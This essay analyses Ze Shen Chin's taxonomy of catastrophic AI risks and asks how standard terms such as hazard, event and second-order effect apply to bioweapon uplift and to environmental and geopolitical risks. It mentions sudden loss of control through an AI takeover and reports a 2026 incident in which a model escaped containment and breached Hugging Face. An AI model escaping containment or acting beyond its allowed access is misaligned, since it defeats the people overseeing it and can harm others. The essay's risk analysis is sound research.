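# Second-order hazards in catastrophic AI risk taxonomies, and how to define hazard and event for them

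## From a source of danger to a harm: the terms and a direct example

Researchers take much of their vocabulary for the dangers of AI from older fields of risk management. In its simplest form, this vocabulary describes a source of danger, an event, and the harm people suffer as a result. It works well for some AI risks but poorly for others, mainly those in which AI causes harm indirectly.

If someone uses an AI model to help design and produce a biological weapon, then releases it and kills many people, an analyst can easily identify the source of danger, the event and the harm because each step leads to the next. This is harder when two powers race to build advanced AI, their relations worsen over several years, and an incident that may have nothing to do with AI, such as a collision at sea, starts a war. AI's contribution is the tension that had built up before the incident, and almost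 any incident could have started the fighting.

### The terms

In *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025), Ze Shen Chin applies the standard vocabulary to cases like these. Chin takes most of the definitions from two families of standards published by the International Organization for Standardization (ISO).

One family deals with risk in general, and its main text is ISO 31000, a guideline published as ISO's *Risk management* (2018). (A third edition was at the committee-draft stage in mid-2026, according to the project page for ISO's *Risk management*.) The guideline defines risk as the "effect of uncertainty on objectives". An effect is any deviation from what people expected, good or bad, so a firm whose product sells far better than planned has also met a risk in this sense. People usually express a risk in terms of its sources, the events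 that might occur, their consequences and their likelihood. A risk source is any element that can give rise to risk, alone or in combination with others. An event is an "occurrence or change of a particular set of circumstances", and a consequence is an outcome of an event that affects objectives.

ISO 31000 has no entry for "hazard". Chin takes the word from the family of safety standards, specifically ISO 14971, the standard for makers of medical devices. That standard, ISO's *Medical devices* (2019), defines a hazard as a "potential source of harm", and harm as injury or damage to people's health, or damage to property or the environment. ISO/IEC's *Safety aspects* (2014), also called Guide 51, is a guide for committees that write safety standards, and it gives the same two definitions. It also has its own definition of risk, which is the probability of harm combined with its severity.

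A drum of flammable solvent in a storeroom is a hazard. People working beside it are in what ISO/IEC Guide 51 calls a hazardous situation, which means only that they are exposed to the hazard. If the solvent leaks and catches fire, that is the event. The resulting burns are the consequence, and they are also a harm because they injure people. A worn valve and a missing sprinkler are risk sources because each adds to the risk in combination with the drum, though few safety engineers would call the missing sprinkler a hazard.

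These words describe the role something plays in a chain of causes more than the kind of thing it is. ISO 31000 notes that an event can be a risk source and that a consequence can escalate "through cascading and cumulative effects". The fire, for example, is an event for the owner of the storeroom and a risk source for the town downwind. ISO's vocabulary standard, whose text is identical in the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Risk Management* (2022), also allows a hazard to be a risk source. The definitions therefore allow an analyst to divide a long chain of causes at any of several points, and each choice gives a different hazard and a different event.

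Borrowing from both families causes a problem, though a small one in simple cases. ISO 31000 is about risks that organizations face, and its definition of risk refers to the organization's own objectives. An AI developer could meet all of its commercial objectives while strangers died because of how someone used its model. For catastrophes, the objectives have to be those of society at large. Guide 51 avoids this problem because its definition of risk counts harm to anyone, regardless of the organization's objectives.

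Chin defines catastrophic risk as the risk of widespread and significant harm, such as several million deaths or severe disruption of the global social and political order. Existential risk, which threatens humanity's long-term potential, is a subset. Including political disruption makes Chin's definition of harm broader than the one in the safety standards, which covers health, property and the environment but not the collapse of a government. Chin also counts emotional harm, economic harm and loss of autonomy.

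### Sorting risks and tracing them

A taxonomy sorts risks into classes. One of the many Chin cites, a 2023 overview by Dan Hendrycks, Mantas Mazeika and Thomas Woodside, has four: malicious use, AI race, organizational risks and rogue AIs. With these classes, someone can check a list of worries for gaps or assign each class to a different team. But a team can't learn from the label "malicious use" what steps would lead to a disaster or where they could stop it.

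A pathway model takes one risk and follows it from the source of danger to the harm. Chin's models are flowcharts of what leads to what. They contain no numbers, unlike risk models in finance, which usually contain probability distributions. Chin prefers "risk pathway modeling" to the more familiar "threat modeling" because a threat implies someone who threatens, and some AI risks have no such person.

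Chin's paper does both for six risks. CBRN risk covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Cyber offense is the use of AI to attack computer systems. Sudden loss of control is a rapid takeover by a superintelligent AI. Gradual loss of control is the spread of AI through the economy until people no longer steer it. Environmental risk comes from the energy AI consumes, and geopolitical risk comes from the race between states to develop AI. Chin chose CBRN, cyber offense and sudden loss of control because AI developers typically test their models for the relevant capabilities. Chin included the other three because they combine the paper's dimensions differently and because more people now regard them as credible routes to catastrophe.

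The sorting part of the paper places each risk on seven dimensions:

- Intent: does someone mean to cause the harm, or is it an accident?
- Competency: does the AI succeed at something people do not want, or fail at something they do want?
- Entity: does the risk come from humans, from AI, or from both together?
- Polarity: is there one agent, or do several interact?
- Linearity: does the harm follow along a simple chain, or through feedback loops and cascades?
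- Reach: does the harm stay with those involved in the activity, or spill over to third parties?
- Order: is the harm a direct effect of AI, or an effect of an effect?

In the tracing part, Chin first reduces each risk to one hazard, one event and one consequence, then draws a fuller flowchart for an example scenario.

| Risk | Hazard | Event | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| CBRN | Model with CBRN capabilities | Release of a CBRN agent | Mass injury and loss of life |
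| Cyber offense | Model with offensive cyber capabilities | A cyberattack | Compromised infrastructure, disrupted supply chains, more international conflict |
| Sudden loss of control | AI with superintelligent capabilities | AI creates bioweapons and builds drones | Human extinction |
| Gradual loss of control | AIs with general capabilities | AI displaces human labour | Humans lose autonomy |
| Environmental | Energy-intensive data centers | Growing use of carbon-intensive energy | Environmental harm |
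| Geopolitical | Destabilized geopolitical environment | Could be any event | International conflict and war |

Each triple stands for one scenario, and Chin does not claim that the scenarios cover every way a risk could play out. The six risks are not a complete list either.

### The biological case, step by step

The CBRN row is the clearest in the table. Chin classes the risk on the dimensions as intentional, competent, human, single-agent, linear, internalized and first-order, meaning that a person uses a capable model on purpose, the model works as asked, and the harm follows directly. The label "internalized" is odd, because it is supposed to mean that the consequences fall mostly on those directly involved in the activity, and most victims of an engineered pandemic would be bystanders. Perhaps Chin reserves "externalized" for side effects, such as pollution, and treats the victims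 of an attack as its targets, but the paper's definition does not make that distinction.

The flowchart for the biological scenario starts with a biological design tool, a specialized AI system that helps scientists design biological molecules or organisms. A developer builds and deploys the tool, and a malicious actor uses it to help design, produce and release a biological agent. People then fall ill and die. General-purpose language models can also guide someone through work they could not otherwise do. In both cases AI provides what the field calls uplift, which means it makes some steps of an existing route to a weapon easier.

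When Chin wrote, researchers disagreed about how much AI increases biological risk. Chin cites Aidan Peppin and colleagues, who found that the literature then available did not support the claim that public language models significantly increase this risk, and Roger Brent and Greg McKelvey, who found that recent models could give significant guidance to a motivated actor. Chin considers the risk clearer when people combine language models with biological tools. Because the disagreement is about the size of AI's contribution, someone on either side could draw the same flowchart.

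The paper's historical parallel is the 2001 anthrax attack, in which someone mailed spores to targets in the United States, killing five people and infecting 17 others. Investigators concluded that the perpetrator had highly sophisticated laboratory equipment and knew how to grow, harvest, store and dry highly purified spores. The attack involved no modern AI, but these skills are a fair guide to where a model could help someone who lacks them. That person would still need equipment as well as advice to produce a weapon.

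Chin places safeguards at both ends of the chain. Upstream, a developer can reduce the design tool's capabilities. Downstream, governments and health services can make a pandemic less likely or less severe. Chin's general list of measures against intentional misuse applies to everything the malicious actor does in between. The steps and their corresponding safeguards are as follows.

1. **A developer builds the tool.** The developer can leave out or remove the dangerous capability, or decide not to build the tool at all. In the ISO vocabulary that the Bureau of Indian Standards reproduces, these are the options of removing the risk source and of avoiding the risk by not starting the activity.
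2. **The malicious actor gets access.** The developer can check who its customers are and protect the model against theft. The capability still exists, and the safeguard changes only the likelihood that it reaches the wrong person.
3. **The actor designs and produces the agent.** The developer can watch for malicious use and cut it off, as long as the actor is still using a service that the developer runs. Once the work moves into a laboratory, others have to notice it.
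4. **The actor releases the agent.** This is the event. Police or intelligence services may still prevent it, but nothing that the developer does to the model at this point will help.
5. **People fall ill.** Early detection, treatment and vaccines limit the consequence.

ISO/IEC Guide 51 similarly makes the probability of harm depend on exposure to the hazard, whether a hazardous event occurs, and the possibilities of avoiding or limiting the harm. It also ranks safe design ahead of guards and protective devices, and those ahead of information for users. Safety built into the design tends to last, whereas guards can fail or people can get around them, and users may ignore instructions. On that ranking, a tool that cannot help with a weapon is better than a dangerous tool available only to customers who pass a check. But the capability that makes the tool dangerous may also be what makes it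 worth having.

### Why the model's capability counts as the hazard

Chin gives two reasons for choosing the model's capability as the hazard. First, the capability is dual-use. A model's knowledge of biology, for example, can advance medical research but can also help someone develop a weapon. Second, developers already test for such capabilities, which Chin compares to hazard analysis in safety engineering, where engineers look for sources of harm before anything has gone wrong.

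The practice that Chin has in mind is well established. *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, describes the usual method as structured tests of what a model can do in a given domain, followed by analysis of the results. The results feed into safety frameworks, the documents in which companies set out how they will handle severe risks. The Forum's *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (2025) explains that, for biology, a threshold marks the level of capability at which a model may need more scrutiny or stronger safeguards. The Forum's *Frontier Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds* (2025) describes safety frameworks as an additional layer for the most severe, large-scale risks and says they have to prepare for capabilities that do not exist yet. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Safety Frameworks and Standards* (2025) picks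 out capability thresholds and predefined risks, among other mechanisms, when it compares these frameworks with international risk standards.

Chin's reason about testing is the stronger of the two. Being dual-use shows that a capability can be a hazard, since a potential source of harm need not be bad in itself (the solvent in the storeroom was there because someone needed it). But laboratory equipment and the skill of drying spores are also dual-use. The model differs from these because a developer can measure its capability and act on the result before release. That is a sensible basis for a choice, as long as nobody mistakes the choice for a finding about causes. Chin acknowledges that many of the six risks lie outside the control of model developers, so attention to the upstream end is necessary but not enough.

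Chin acknowledges "some subjectivity in distinguishing hazards from other risk sources". The paper's working rule is that a hazard is a potential cause of harm whose release leads to an event and then to consequences, which still leaves room for choice. Makers of medical software face the same problem. *Hazard and hazardous situation*, a guide to the medical-device standard by the consultancy Johner Institute, gives the example of a bug that makes a program display the wrong medication, which harms a patient. The bug, the wrong display and the wrong medication are all potential sources of harm, so each fits ISO's definition of a hazard. The institute resolves this by reserving the word for the last link in the causal chain before people are exposed.

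By that rule, the pathogen would be the hazard in the biological case, and the AI model would be one of its causes. A health agency might well prefer to start from the pathogen, while a developer would start from its test results, as Chin does. The choice makes little practical difference here, because an analyst can name the model, the person who misuses it, the laboratory and the pathogen in advance. The agency and the developer would both draw the same chain, with the same places to interrupt it.

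## What makes an effect of AI second-order

Chin calls the biological attack a first-order risk because the deaths follow directly from someone's use of a model. Of the six risks in the paper, only the geopolitical one is labeled "second-order" in the summary table. Chin defines second-order risks as those that "arise as unintended consequences to other initial first-order effects". In Chin's example, the first-order effect is mass unemployment caused by AI automation, and the second-order effect is any political instability and breakdown of society that follows.

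When people protest because they lost their jobs to AI, the AI system itself has little influence on the protests. They might protest just as angrily if a recession or foreign competition had cost them their jobs. How far the unrest goes depends on unemployment benefits, the police and how much people trust their government, and a developer can't learn about any of these by testing a model. That may be why the only measure Chin lists for second-order risks is a proposal for evaluating AI in real-world use.

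"Unintended" is an awkward word in the definition because intent is already a separate dimension in Chin's scheme. If a government helped to automate a rival's industries hoping to cause unrest there, the unrest would come about in the same way as in Chin's example, and it would be odd to call it first-order only because someone wanted it. Without that word, a second-order effect is any effect that arises from a first-order effect.

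### Properties that are easy to mistake for order

Chin separates order from two other dimensions, reach and linearity. Economists call harm that reaches third parties an externality. Chin classes environmental risk as externalized because emissions from data centers harm people who have never used AI, and as first-order because the emissions come directly from powering the machines. A second-order effect can also fall on those involved. If a company's faulty AI product injures someone and customers then leave, the lost sales are a second-order effect on the company itself.

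Order is also separate from linearity, the dimension that covers feedback loops and cascades. A non-linear effect can be first-order, as in the "flash crash" of May 6, 2010, which Chin uses as a precedent for gradual loss of control. The leading US stock indices fell and recovered in less than half an hour, and almost $1 trillion in market value disappeared during that time. Investigators found that one very large sell order had set off further selling by high-frequency trading algorithms. The effect was first-order because the losses came directly from what the algorithms did. In *The Systemic Environmental Risks of Artificial Intelligence*, Schön, Hoffmann and Becker (2025) describe a second-order effect that is linear. Travelers save money on AI-optimized transport and spend it on extra flights, and this chain contains no feedback loop.

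Chin's geopolitical risk is second-order, externalized and non-linear. Because it is the only second-order risk in the table, a reader could easily mistake the three properties for a single property.

Researchers also conflate order with delay, which is a separate property. *The impacts of artificial intelligence on environmental sustainability and human well-being* (2026), which sorts studies by the level at which impacts arise, defines systemic studies as those that address "indirect, longer-term" impacts. But direct effects can be slow. Chin's precedent for environmental risk is the damage that chlorofluorocarbons, once common in refrigerators, did to the ozone layer. The chemicals destroyed ozone without depending on anyone's response, but the resulting skin cancers took years to appear. Indirect effects can also be quick, as when investors sell a company's shares within hours of hearing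 that AI could replace its product.

Accumulation, in which many small contributions add up to a large harm, does not make an effect second-order. Carbon emissions accumulate, yet Chin classes environmental risk as both linear and first-order. A single event can also have second-order effects without any accumulation.

### Two orders that start from the designer's choices

Chin cites *The Risks of Machine Learning Systems* (Tan, Taeihagh and Baxter, 2022) for the claim that researchers often neglect second-order effects. That paper also divides risks into first-order and second-order, but its first order starts earlier than Chin's. Its first-order risks come from choices people make when they conceive, design and build a system, and concern the ways the system can fail. Its second-order risks come from the consequences of those choices once the system interacts with the world.

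There are nine first-order risks on their list:

- Application: the intended use is dangerous in itself, as with an autonomous weapon.
- Misapplication: people use the system in a way its creators did not intend.
- Algorithm: the model or training method does not suit the task.
- Training and validation data: the data are biased, poor or unlike the conditions of use.
- Robustness: the system fails on unusual or hostile inputs.
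- Design: the developers frame the problem badly or choose the wrong components.
- Implementation: there are bugs in the code.
- Control: people can't shut the system down or override it in time.
- Emergent behavior: the system picks up new behavior after deployment.

Their second-order risks are mostly what other people would call harms. Chin does not go through this list, but the last column below applies Chin's definition to examples from Tan and colleagues.

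| Second-order risk in Tan and colleagues | Example | Order on Chin's definition |
|---|---|---|
| Safety | A self-driving car fails to recognize a pedestrian and runs them over | First |
| Discrimination | A vision system performs worse for some demographic groups | First |
| Security | An attacker alters an image so that a model misclassifies it | First |
| Privacy | Someone extracts personal data from a trained model | First |
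| Environmental | A system consumes energy in training and use | First |
| Environmental | Bus passengers switch to private self-driving cars, so traffic grows | Second |
| Organizational | A company loses its reputation after its system causes harm | Second |
| Other ethical risks | Design choices that favor the company fan religious tensions, and violence follows | Second |

So most of what Tan and colleagues call second-order is first-order for Chin, because they use "first-order" for the fault in the system, before it affects anybody outside the company. In their scheme, unrest after mass unemployment would probably belong among the higher-order risks from "knock-on effects", which they acknowledge but do not explore.

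The difference matters in practice because Tan and colleagues argue that practitioners can safely drop a second-order risk if the system is not vulnerable to the first-order risk associated with it. They also argue that fixing first-order risks will naturally reduce second-order ones. This is reasonable for the car and the pedestrian, but it fails for Chin's example, because an AI system that does clerical work without mistakes will put more clerks out of work than one that keeps making them. Anyone who applied the rule to Chin's second-order effects would dismiss the risk of unemployment for the system that causes the most of it.

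Tan and colleagues also provide weak support for Chin's claim that researchers neglect political unrest and similar effects. Chin may well be right, but Tan and colleagues did not study this. They found that older software risk assessments mostly ignored the outside world. For example, only two of the 64 software risks in one taxonomy concerned users. But they also found that impact assessments of algorithms do consider harm to society, and they criticize the assessors for focusing mainly on discrimination or failing to trace the harm back to decisions about the system.

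### Whether anyone can count the steps

"Second-order" sounds like a number, and in "automation, unemployment, unrest" the count seems obvious. But someone could describe the same case in more detail:

1. A firm installs an AI system that does clerical work.
2. The firm dismisses its clerks.
3. The clerks can't find similar jobs.
4. They fall behind on their rent.
5. They blame the government.
6. They join protests.
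7. Protesters and police fight in the streets.

If installing the system is the starting point, the dismissals are the first effect and the fighting is the sixth. The case is the same but described in more detail. A newspaper could leave out the steps in between and write that AI causes riots, which would make the riots first-order.

The choice of starting point is just as open. An analyst could begin with the race between developers that made the system cheap, or with a design choice, as Tan and colleagues do, which would raise the order of every later effect. Loops make effects even harder to order. Riots may frighten off investors and cost more people their jobs, so that unemployment comes both before and after the unrest. In *Understanding the Indirect Effects of Interactive Systems Within Systems of Systems*, Bornes, Letondal and Vingerhoeds (2024) make this objection to an International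 Telecommunication Union (ITU) method that arranges effects in a tree, where a consequence can't become a cause again. They draw causal loops instead.

Environmental researchers have for years classified the effects of digital technology as first-, second- or third-order, but they disagree about where the same effect belongs. The clearest case is the rebound effect, in which people use more of something because it has become cheaper or more efficient, cancelling part or all of the saving. Kunkel, Campbell-Verduyn and colleagues (2026), in *Tackling "AI against sustainability"*, call it third-order, after the production, operation and disposal of AI systems (first) and the direct results of applying them in some sector (second). Bornes and colleagues class it as second-order, using ITU definitions. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) also uses "second-order" for systemic effects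 such as rebound. *Integrating ethical, societal and environmental issues into algorithm design courses* (2025) starts its numbering with the rebound itself, so extra consumption of the cheaper service is first-order.

Some of these schemes don't really count steps. *Unraveling the Hidden Environmental Impacts of AI Solutions for Environment* (2021) defines first-order impacts as those from the life cycle of the equipment, second-order impacts as the difference AI makes to whatever it is applied to, such as a building, and third-order impacts as the changes in technology or society that the application brings about. An effect keeps its class however finely someone describes the path to it, which avoids the problem of detail. But the class number doesn't measure how far the effect is from the AI, and the third class includes everything from one person's changed habits to the transformation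 of a society.

An effect's order can differ greatly from the number of causal steps behind it, as in the case of a second-hand clothing platform that Bornes and colleagues analyze. Some sellers spend their earnings on new clothes they don't need, which is a second-order effect in the scheme. Charities lose donations because people sell clothes they would once have given away, which is a higher-order effect. Yet a charity loses a donation as soon as someone decides to sell, while the new clothes are bought only after a sale. The lost donations rank higher because they reflect a wider change in habits, and Bornes and colleagues write that effects of a higher order are larger in scale.

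### Two repairs

One possible fix is to count a step only where people react to an effect of AI. Joining a protest would then count as a step, but falling behind on the rent would not, because it is not a reaction. The attacker with the biological design tool is using AI rather than reacting to one of its effects, so that attack stays first-order. The harm from emissions also stays first-order, as it is for Chin, because emissions warm the atmosphere whether or not anyone responds.

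This reaction test does not classify every effect clearly. Some mass unemployment comes from reactions, although Chin's example treats all of it as first-order. A firm that buys no AI may still close because an automated competitor undercuts it, and its workers then lose their jobs through a second-order effect. The test also depends on whether people or algorithms react. In the flash crash, algorithms reacted to each other's sales. If human traders had sold the same contracts in the same sequence, the later losses would have been second-order. As AI agents take over more decisions from people, some effects that would have been second-order will count as first-order, even though the harm is the same. An analyst could count reactions by AI agents as well, but order would then start to overlap with polarity, Chin's dimension for whether several agents interact.

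Another solution is to start counting at the first harmful effect. If unemployment is the first harm, the unrest it causes is second-order, whether the chain began with the design, the sale or the race between developers. But the count then depends on how harm is defined. Chin counts a lost job as a harm, but under the narrower ISO safety definition it isn't one, and the first harm in the chain may be an injury in a riot.

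The harm test also gives the wrong answer when a chain starts with a benefit. Kunkel and colleagues cite an industry estimate that AI and digitalization can cut the cost of producing oil and gas by 10–20%. Cheaper production can raise demand and slow the move away from fossil fuels. The lower cost benefits the producer and its customers, so the first harm is the pollution from the extra fuel, and the harm test classifies it as first-order. But that pollution depends on buyers responding to a lower price, just as the unrest depends on workers responding to the loss of their jobs. The test would also classify the war in Chin's geopolitical risk as first-order for anyone who does not count tension between states as a harm in itself.

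For these reasons the reaction test, though imperfect, is the better of the two. Order matters in practice because a developer can measure what a model does but can't learn from the model how other people will respond, and the reaction test separates effects on that basis. It works best as a yes-or-no question (does the harm depend on people reacting to an earlier effect?), and someone still has to specify which effects of AI come first.

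### Gradual loss of control

In the September 23, 2025 version of Chin's paper, the order of gradual loss of control is "variable" in the text but "first-order" in the summary table. The text and table also differ on competency, which is "variable" in the text and "competent" in the table, so the mismatches may just be left over from an earlier draft. It still matters which entry is right.

In Chin's scenario, AI displaces human labor, people can no longer afford basic necessities, and they lose their autonomy. This begins with the same job losses as the unemployment example. If mass unemployment is the first-order effect there, whatever follows from it here ought to be second-order. The harm test gives the same result, because losing one's job is already an economic harm. Under the reaction test, the result depends on whether an effect requires someone to react. People who lose their income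 can't pay for food whether or not anyone reacts, so that effect isn't second-order under this test. If politicians then stop listening to citizens whose work is no longer needed, that is a reaction, and the citizens' loss of political influence is second-order.

Chin also describes the risk more broadly, as less severe disruptions that accumulate and weaken society until a critical event causes a catastrophe. Those disruptions could be first-order or second-order, so "variable" is a better entry than "first-order", which fits only some versions of the scenario.

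### Environmental effects

Chin calls environmental risk first-order, but Tan and colleagues call it second-order. In an expert assessment for the German Informatics Society, Schön and colleagues divide it into the direct footprint and systemic environmental risks. The direct footprint covers raw material mining, chip manufacture, data center construction, electricity and water use, and electronic waste. Systemic environmental risks cover everything else.

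Their definition of the systemic part covers large-scale harms across several sectors that arise less from AI's own use of resources than from its interactions with society and ecosystems. These harms spread through indirect channels and feedback loops, and can be non-linear, hard to attribute, irreversible, unequal and cumulative. The definition therefore combines order, linearity, reach and accumulation in one category. It describes the worst cases reasonably well, but leaves unclear how to classify an effect that has only some of these features.

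The rebound effects in the assessment count as second-order under the reaction test. When a delivery company uses AI to plan its routes, each parcel takes less fuel and arrives sooner, so customers may order more often and the vans may drive further in total. A household robot saves its owner time, which the owner may spend traveling.

Other examples under the systemic heading are first-order. An AI system that minimizes the cost of a supply chain might select a carbon-intensive shipping route over rail. The emissions result directly from that selection, which happens because the system's designers left emissions out of what it optimizes. A technical failure in AI that helps run critical infrastructure could also spread between sectors. The spread would be non-linear and possibly very fast, but it would not require people to react at any point.

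The direct footprint also has some second-order causes. Schön and colleagues cite a finding by Meta that its electricity demand for AI kept growing despite large gains in efficiency, because those gains encouraged new uses. Google reported emissions 51% higher in 2024 than in 2019, despite better efficiency and more renewable energy, though that figure covers the whole company and does not show how much of the rise is due to rebound. The electricity a data center uses is a first-order effect of running AI. There are so many data centers partly because people used more computing as it became cheaper, and that increase in use is a second-order effect. Chin's pathway starts with demand for AI and leaves out the causes of that demand.

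Even a rough division is useful, because researchers can measure some of these effects far better than others. *Unraveling the Hidden Environmental Impacts of AI Solutions for Environment* applies life-cycle assessment, which adds up a product's impacts from manufacture to disposal, to both the equipment and the thing AI is applied to, but it leaves out wider changes in society. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* calls these wider effects important but often speculative and particularly hard to model. Schön and colleagues also report an "attribution problem", in which researchers may be able to estimate the total impact but struggle to assign it to a particular model or company.

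Indirect effects also differ from direct ones in that they can be beneficial. In *A Methodology for Assessing the Environmental Effects Induced by ICT Services* (2020), the direct footprint is always a burden because making and running computers takes energy and materials, but the effects of using the technology can be good or bad. Kunkel and colleagues apply much the same reasoning to AI. Better video calls, for instance, might persuade some people to travel less.

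### The Hugging Face breach

The same is true outside environmental research. In July 2026, news broke that an OpenAI model had escaped containment and breached Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. The breach was a first-order effect because the model itself carried it out. Axios' *These 5 AI risks have the highest potential for catastrophe* (2026), published the following week, described the news as adding to the debate about what can go wrong with AI while governments and companies were racing to deploy more capable systems.

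That debate is a second-order effect on either test, because people were reacting to the breach and the breach was already a harm. It also appeared within days rather than years. But a debate about safety injures nobody, and it could do some good. If the company responds by isolating its test systems better, or officials respond by requiring developers to report such incidents, the breach will have made another one less likely. Other reactions could be harmful, for example if criminals copied the method. An analyst who traces only the harmful effects of the breach will count the criminals' response but not the company's or the officials', and will probably overestimate the risk.

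## Whether a hazard can be a bad state of affairs

Chin's geopolitical risk is the only second-order risk in the summary table, and also the one whose hazard Chin finds hard to choose, for two reasons. The event is hard to name because almost any incident could start the war. The hazard itself, a tense relationship between states, is also bad before any incident takes place, whereas Chin's other hazards can be neutral.

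If the second reason were sound, it would matter well beyond this case. Many indirect effects of AI, such as unrest, distrust and tension, are bad from the start, so they would be hard to classify as hazards.

### Chin's geopolitical entry

Chin begins with states that see AI as a powerful technology and race to develop it before their rivals, which may raise tension between them. Chin quotes David Sacks, then the US "AI and Crypto Czar", as saying that the country "must win the AI race". The hazard is a "destabilized geopolitical environment", the event could be anything, and the consequence is international conflict and war. The flowchart leads from the race to heightened tension and then to a catastrophic war. Chin's safeguards are mostly about managing relations between states, and less about how companies develop or deploy AI.

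The historical precedent is the Cold War. The United States and the Soviet Union never fought each other directly, but their rivalry contributed to wars in places such as Vietnam and Afghanistan. Chin attributes these wars largely to local and regional conditions, and treats their greater scale and intensity as the second-order effect of the rivalry. The Cold War is therefore a good precedent for tension that makes wars worse, but a weaker one for tension that starts them.

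Chin's argument about the hazard is short:

1. Other hazards can be neutral.
2. A destabilized geopolitical environment is inherently undesirable.
3. So it is less straightforward to designate it as a hazard.

Chin attributes the difficulty mainly to the risk being second-order. The argument therefore depends on two doubtful assumptions: that hazards are normally neutral, and that this one is different because it is second-order.

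### Where the idea of a neutral hazard comes from

The ISO definition of a hazard, a "potential source of harm", doesn't specify whether the source is good, bad or neither. A useful drum of solvent in a storeroom and an unwanted puddle of solvent on the floor are both hazards.

One likely origin of the idea is that Chin treats model capabilities as hazards because they are dual-use. A dual-use capability has a good use by definition, so any hazard chosen for being dual-use will be at least neutral. This reasoning fits the biological, cyber and general capabilities that Chin lists as hazards. It fits energy-intensive data centers less well, since people want the computing but not the high energy use.

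Another likely origin is bow-tie analysis, a method that safety teams use in aviation and the chemical industry. A bow-tie diagram has one event in the middle, with possible causes ("threats") on the left and possible outcomes ("consequences") on the right. The UK Civil Aviation Authority calls the middle event the "top event" and defines it as the release of a hazard or the loss of control over it. Analysts can add controls on either side, with the preventive ones on the left. In the authority's example, the hazard is driving on a busy motorway and the top event is losing control of the car. A burst tire could be a threat, and injuries a consequence.

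In this method, the hazard is usually something people want to do. Australia's Defence Aviation Safety Authority (DASA), in *Chapter 14 Annex D*, describes it as the "desired activity within the normal operating environment", before anyone has lost control. Wolters Kluwer (2022), a software vendor, similarly describes it as "the desired state or activity in normal business". Chin's working rule, that the "release" of a hazard leads to an event, uses the same vocabulary, which may explain the expectation that a hazard is neutral.

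Even in bow-tie analysis, treating a hazard as a normal aspect of an operation is a convention more than a rule. The UK Civil Aviation Authority writes only that a hazard "often" describes such an aspect, and one of its examples is icing conditions, which pilots don't want.

A bow-tie analyst might still treat tension between two powers as the result of a top event rather than as the hazard. The UK Civil Aviation Authority describes that result as an unsafe state that is not yet an accident, which fits a dangerously tense relationship. The hazard would then be the powers' ordinary rivalry, and the top event would be their loss of control over it. But a top event is supposed to be a point in time, and relations that worsen over several years may have no single moment when control is lost.

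The authority lets analysts move the top event left or right if the diagram misses what they care about most. If they moved it right, to the first exchange of fire, the hazard could be two navies operating in the same waters while their governments are on bad terms, which would make the tension part of the hazard.

### Why being second-order does not explain the difficulty

Chin's geopolitical hazard is undesirable mainly because Chin starts the chain late, after something has gone wrong. The other five hazards are things that people build on purpose, and the geopolitical chain could also have started with one, such as a national AI program. If Chin had started the biological chain similarly late, the hazard might have been a finished pathogen in an attacker's freezer, which is also inherently undesirable, but the risk would still be first-order.

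Some second-order hazards are things that people want. Suppose AI's demand for computing leads a government to approve several nuclear power stations. The stations exist because people reacted to an effect of AI, so they are a second-order effect under the reaction test. They are also a potential source of harm, but the government wants them for their electricity.

Whether people want a hazard matters for the choice of safeguards. The UK Civil Aviation Authority notes that people cannot always eliminate a hazard that is part of normal operations, and sometimes should not. Chin makes a similar point about gradual loss of control: people want AI with general capabilities, so the risk is difficult to manage upstream and much of the work has to happen downstream. An undesirable hazard is easier to deal with in this respect. Tension between states, for example, has few benefits to protect (although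 some politicians and arms makers may profit from it), so governments can try to remove it altogether.

### A source, a condition or an event

The definitions of a hazard differ on what kind of thing it is, and this difference affects the geopolitical case more than neutrality does. The ISO definition is the broadest because almost anything can be a source of harm. Tension counts as a hazard because it could lead to a war that kills people. The race that caused the tension and the AI models that the states are racing to build also count, so the definition does not help an analyst choose between them.

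MIL-STD-882E, the US Department of Defense's standard for system safety, defines a hazard as "a real or potential condition that could lead to an unplanned ...", or a series of such events, resulting in death, injury, or damage to property or the environment. The definition is quoted in SEBoK's *System Safety*, an online engineering reference. Tension is a condition, and the definition does not require anyone to want it, but the event it leads to must be unplanned. If two navies start shooting after an accidental collision, tension counts as a hazard in relation to the war that follows, because nobody planned it. The same tension is arguably not a hazard if a government uses the collision as an excuse for an invasion it has long prepared, because that war was planned.

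*Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (Khlaaf, 2023) recommends building AI risk frameworks on this military standard. Khlaaf also defines hazards as conditions that "can result in a system producing harm or undesirable effects". Khlaaf's example is a language model that generates biased text, which disproportionately harms or benefits different groups. This hazard is already undesirable and is a direct effect of AI, so it is another counterexample to Chin's explanation.

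Khlaaf's definition fits tension less well than the military definition does, because Khlaaf's requires a system that produces the harm. Tension would qualify as a hazard if it led an army to rush an unreliable AI targeting system into service, and the system then killed civilians. But in Chin's scenario, the war could start and continue without any AI system doing harm.

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) treats a hazard as an event. Its *Name it to tame it* defines an "AI incident" as an event in which the development or use of an AI system results in actual harm, and an "AI hazard" as an event in which it is potentially harmful. Engineers in chemical plants use the word "hazard" in nearly the opposite way. Primatech, a process-safety consultancy, writes that hazards "exist; they don't happen". It counts the flammable hexane in a tank as a hazard, but not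 a fire.

Under the OECD's short definition, tension can't be a hazard because it is a state, not an event. But the full definitions also cover a "circumstance", which tension could be. The website beSpacific reproduces the definition of an AI hazard as an event, circumstance or series of events in which the development, use or malfunction of AI systems "could plausibly lead to an AI incident". This fits the race better than the tension, because the race involves countries developing AI. The route from the race to a war is indirect, but the OECD's definition of an incident includes harm to which AI "directly or indirectly leads".

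The OECD's *Defining AI incidents and related terms* lets jurisdictions decide which incidents and hazards to address. One country could therefore count an AI race as a hazard while another counted only events involving a particular AI system.

### A system state, and which system it belongs to

Chin recommends Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) for non-linear risks, which include the geopolitical one. Analysts who use STPA begin with the losses they want to avoid and the hazards that could lead to them. They then map who or what controls each process and look for ways each command could be unsafe, for example if it comes too late or not at all. The method suits accidents in which every part works as intended but the parts interact badly.

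The *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) defines a hazard as "a system state or set of conditions" that will lead to a loss if it coincides with worst-case conditions in the system's environment. Leveson and Thomas tell analysts to list only states that people should prevent, such as two aircraft flying too close together, and to leave out states that a system must normally be in to do its job, such as an aircraft being in flight.

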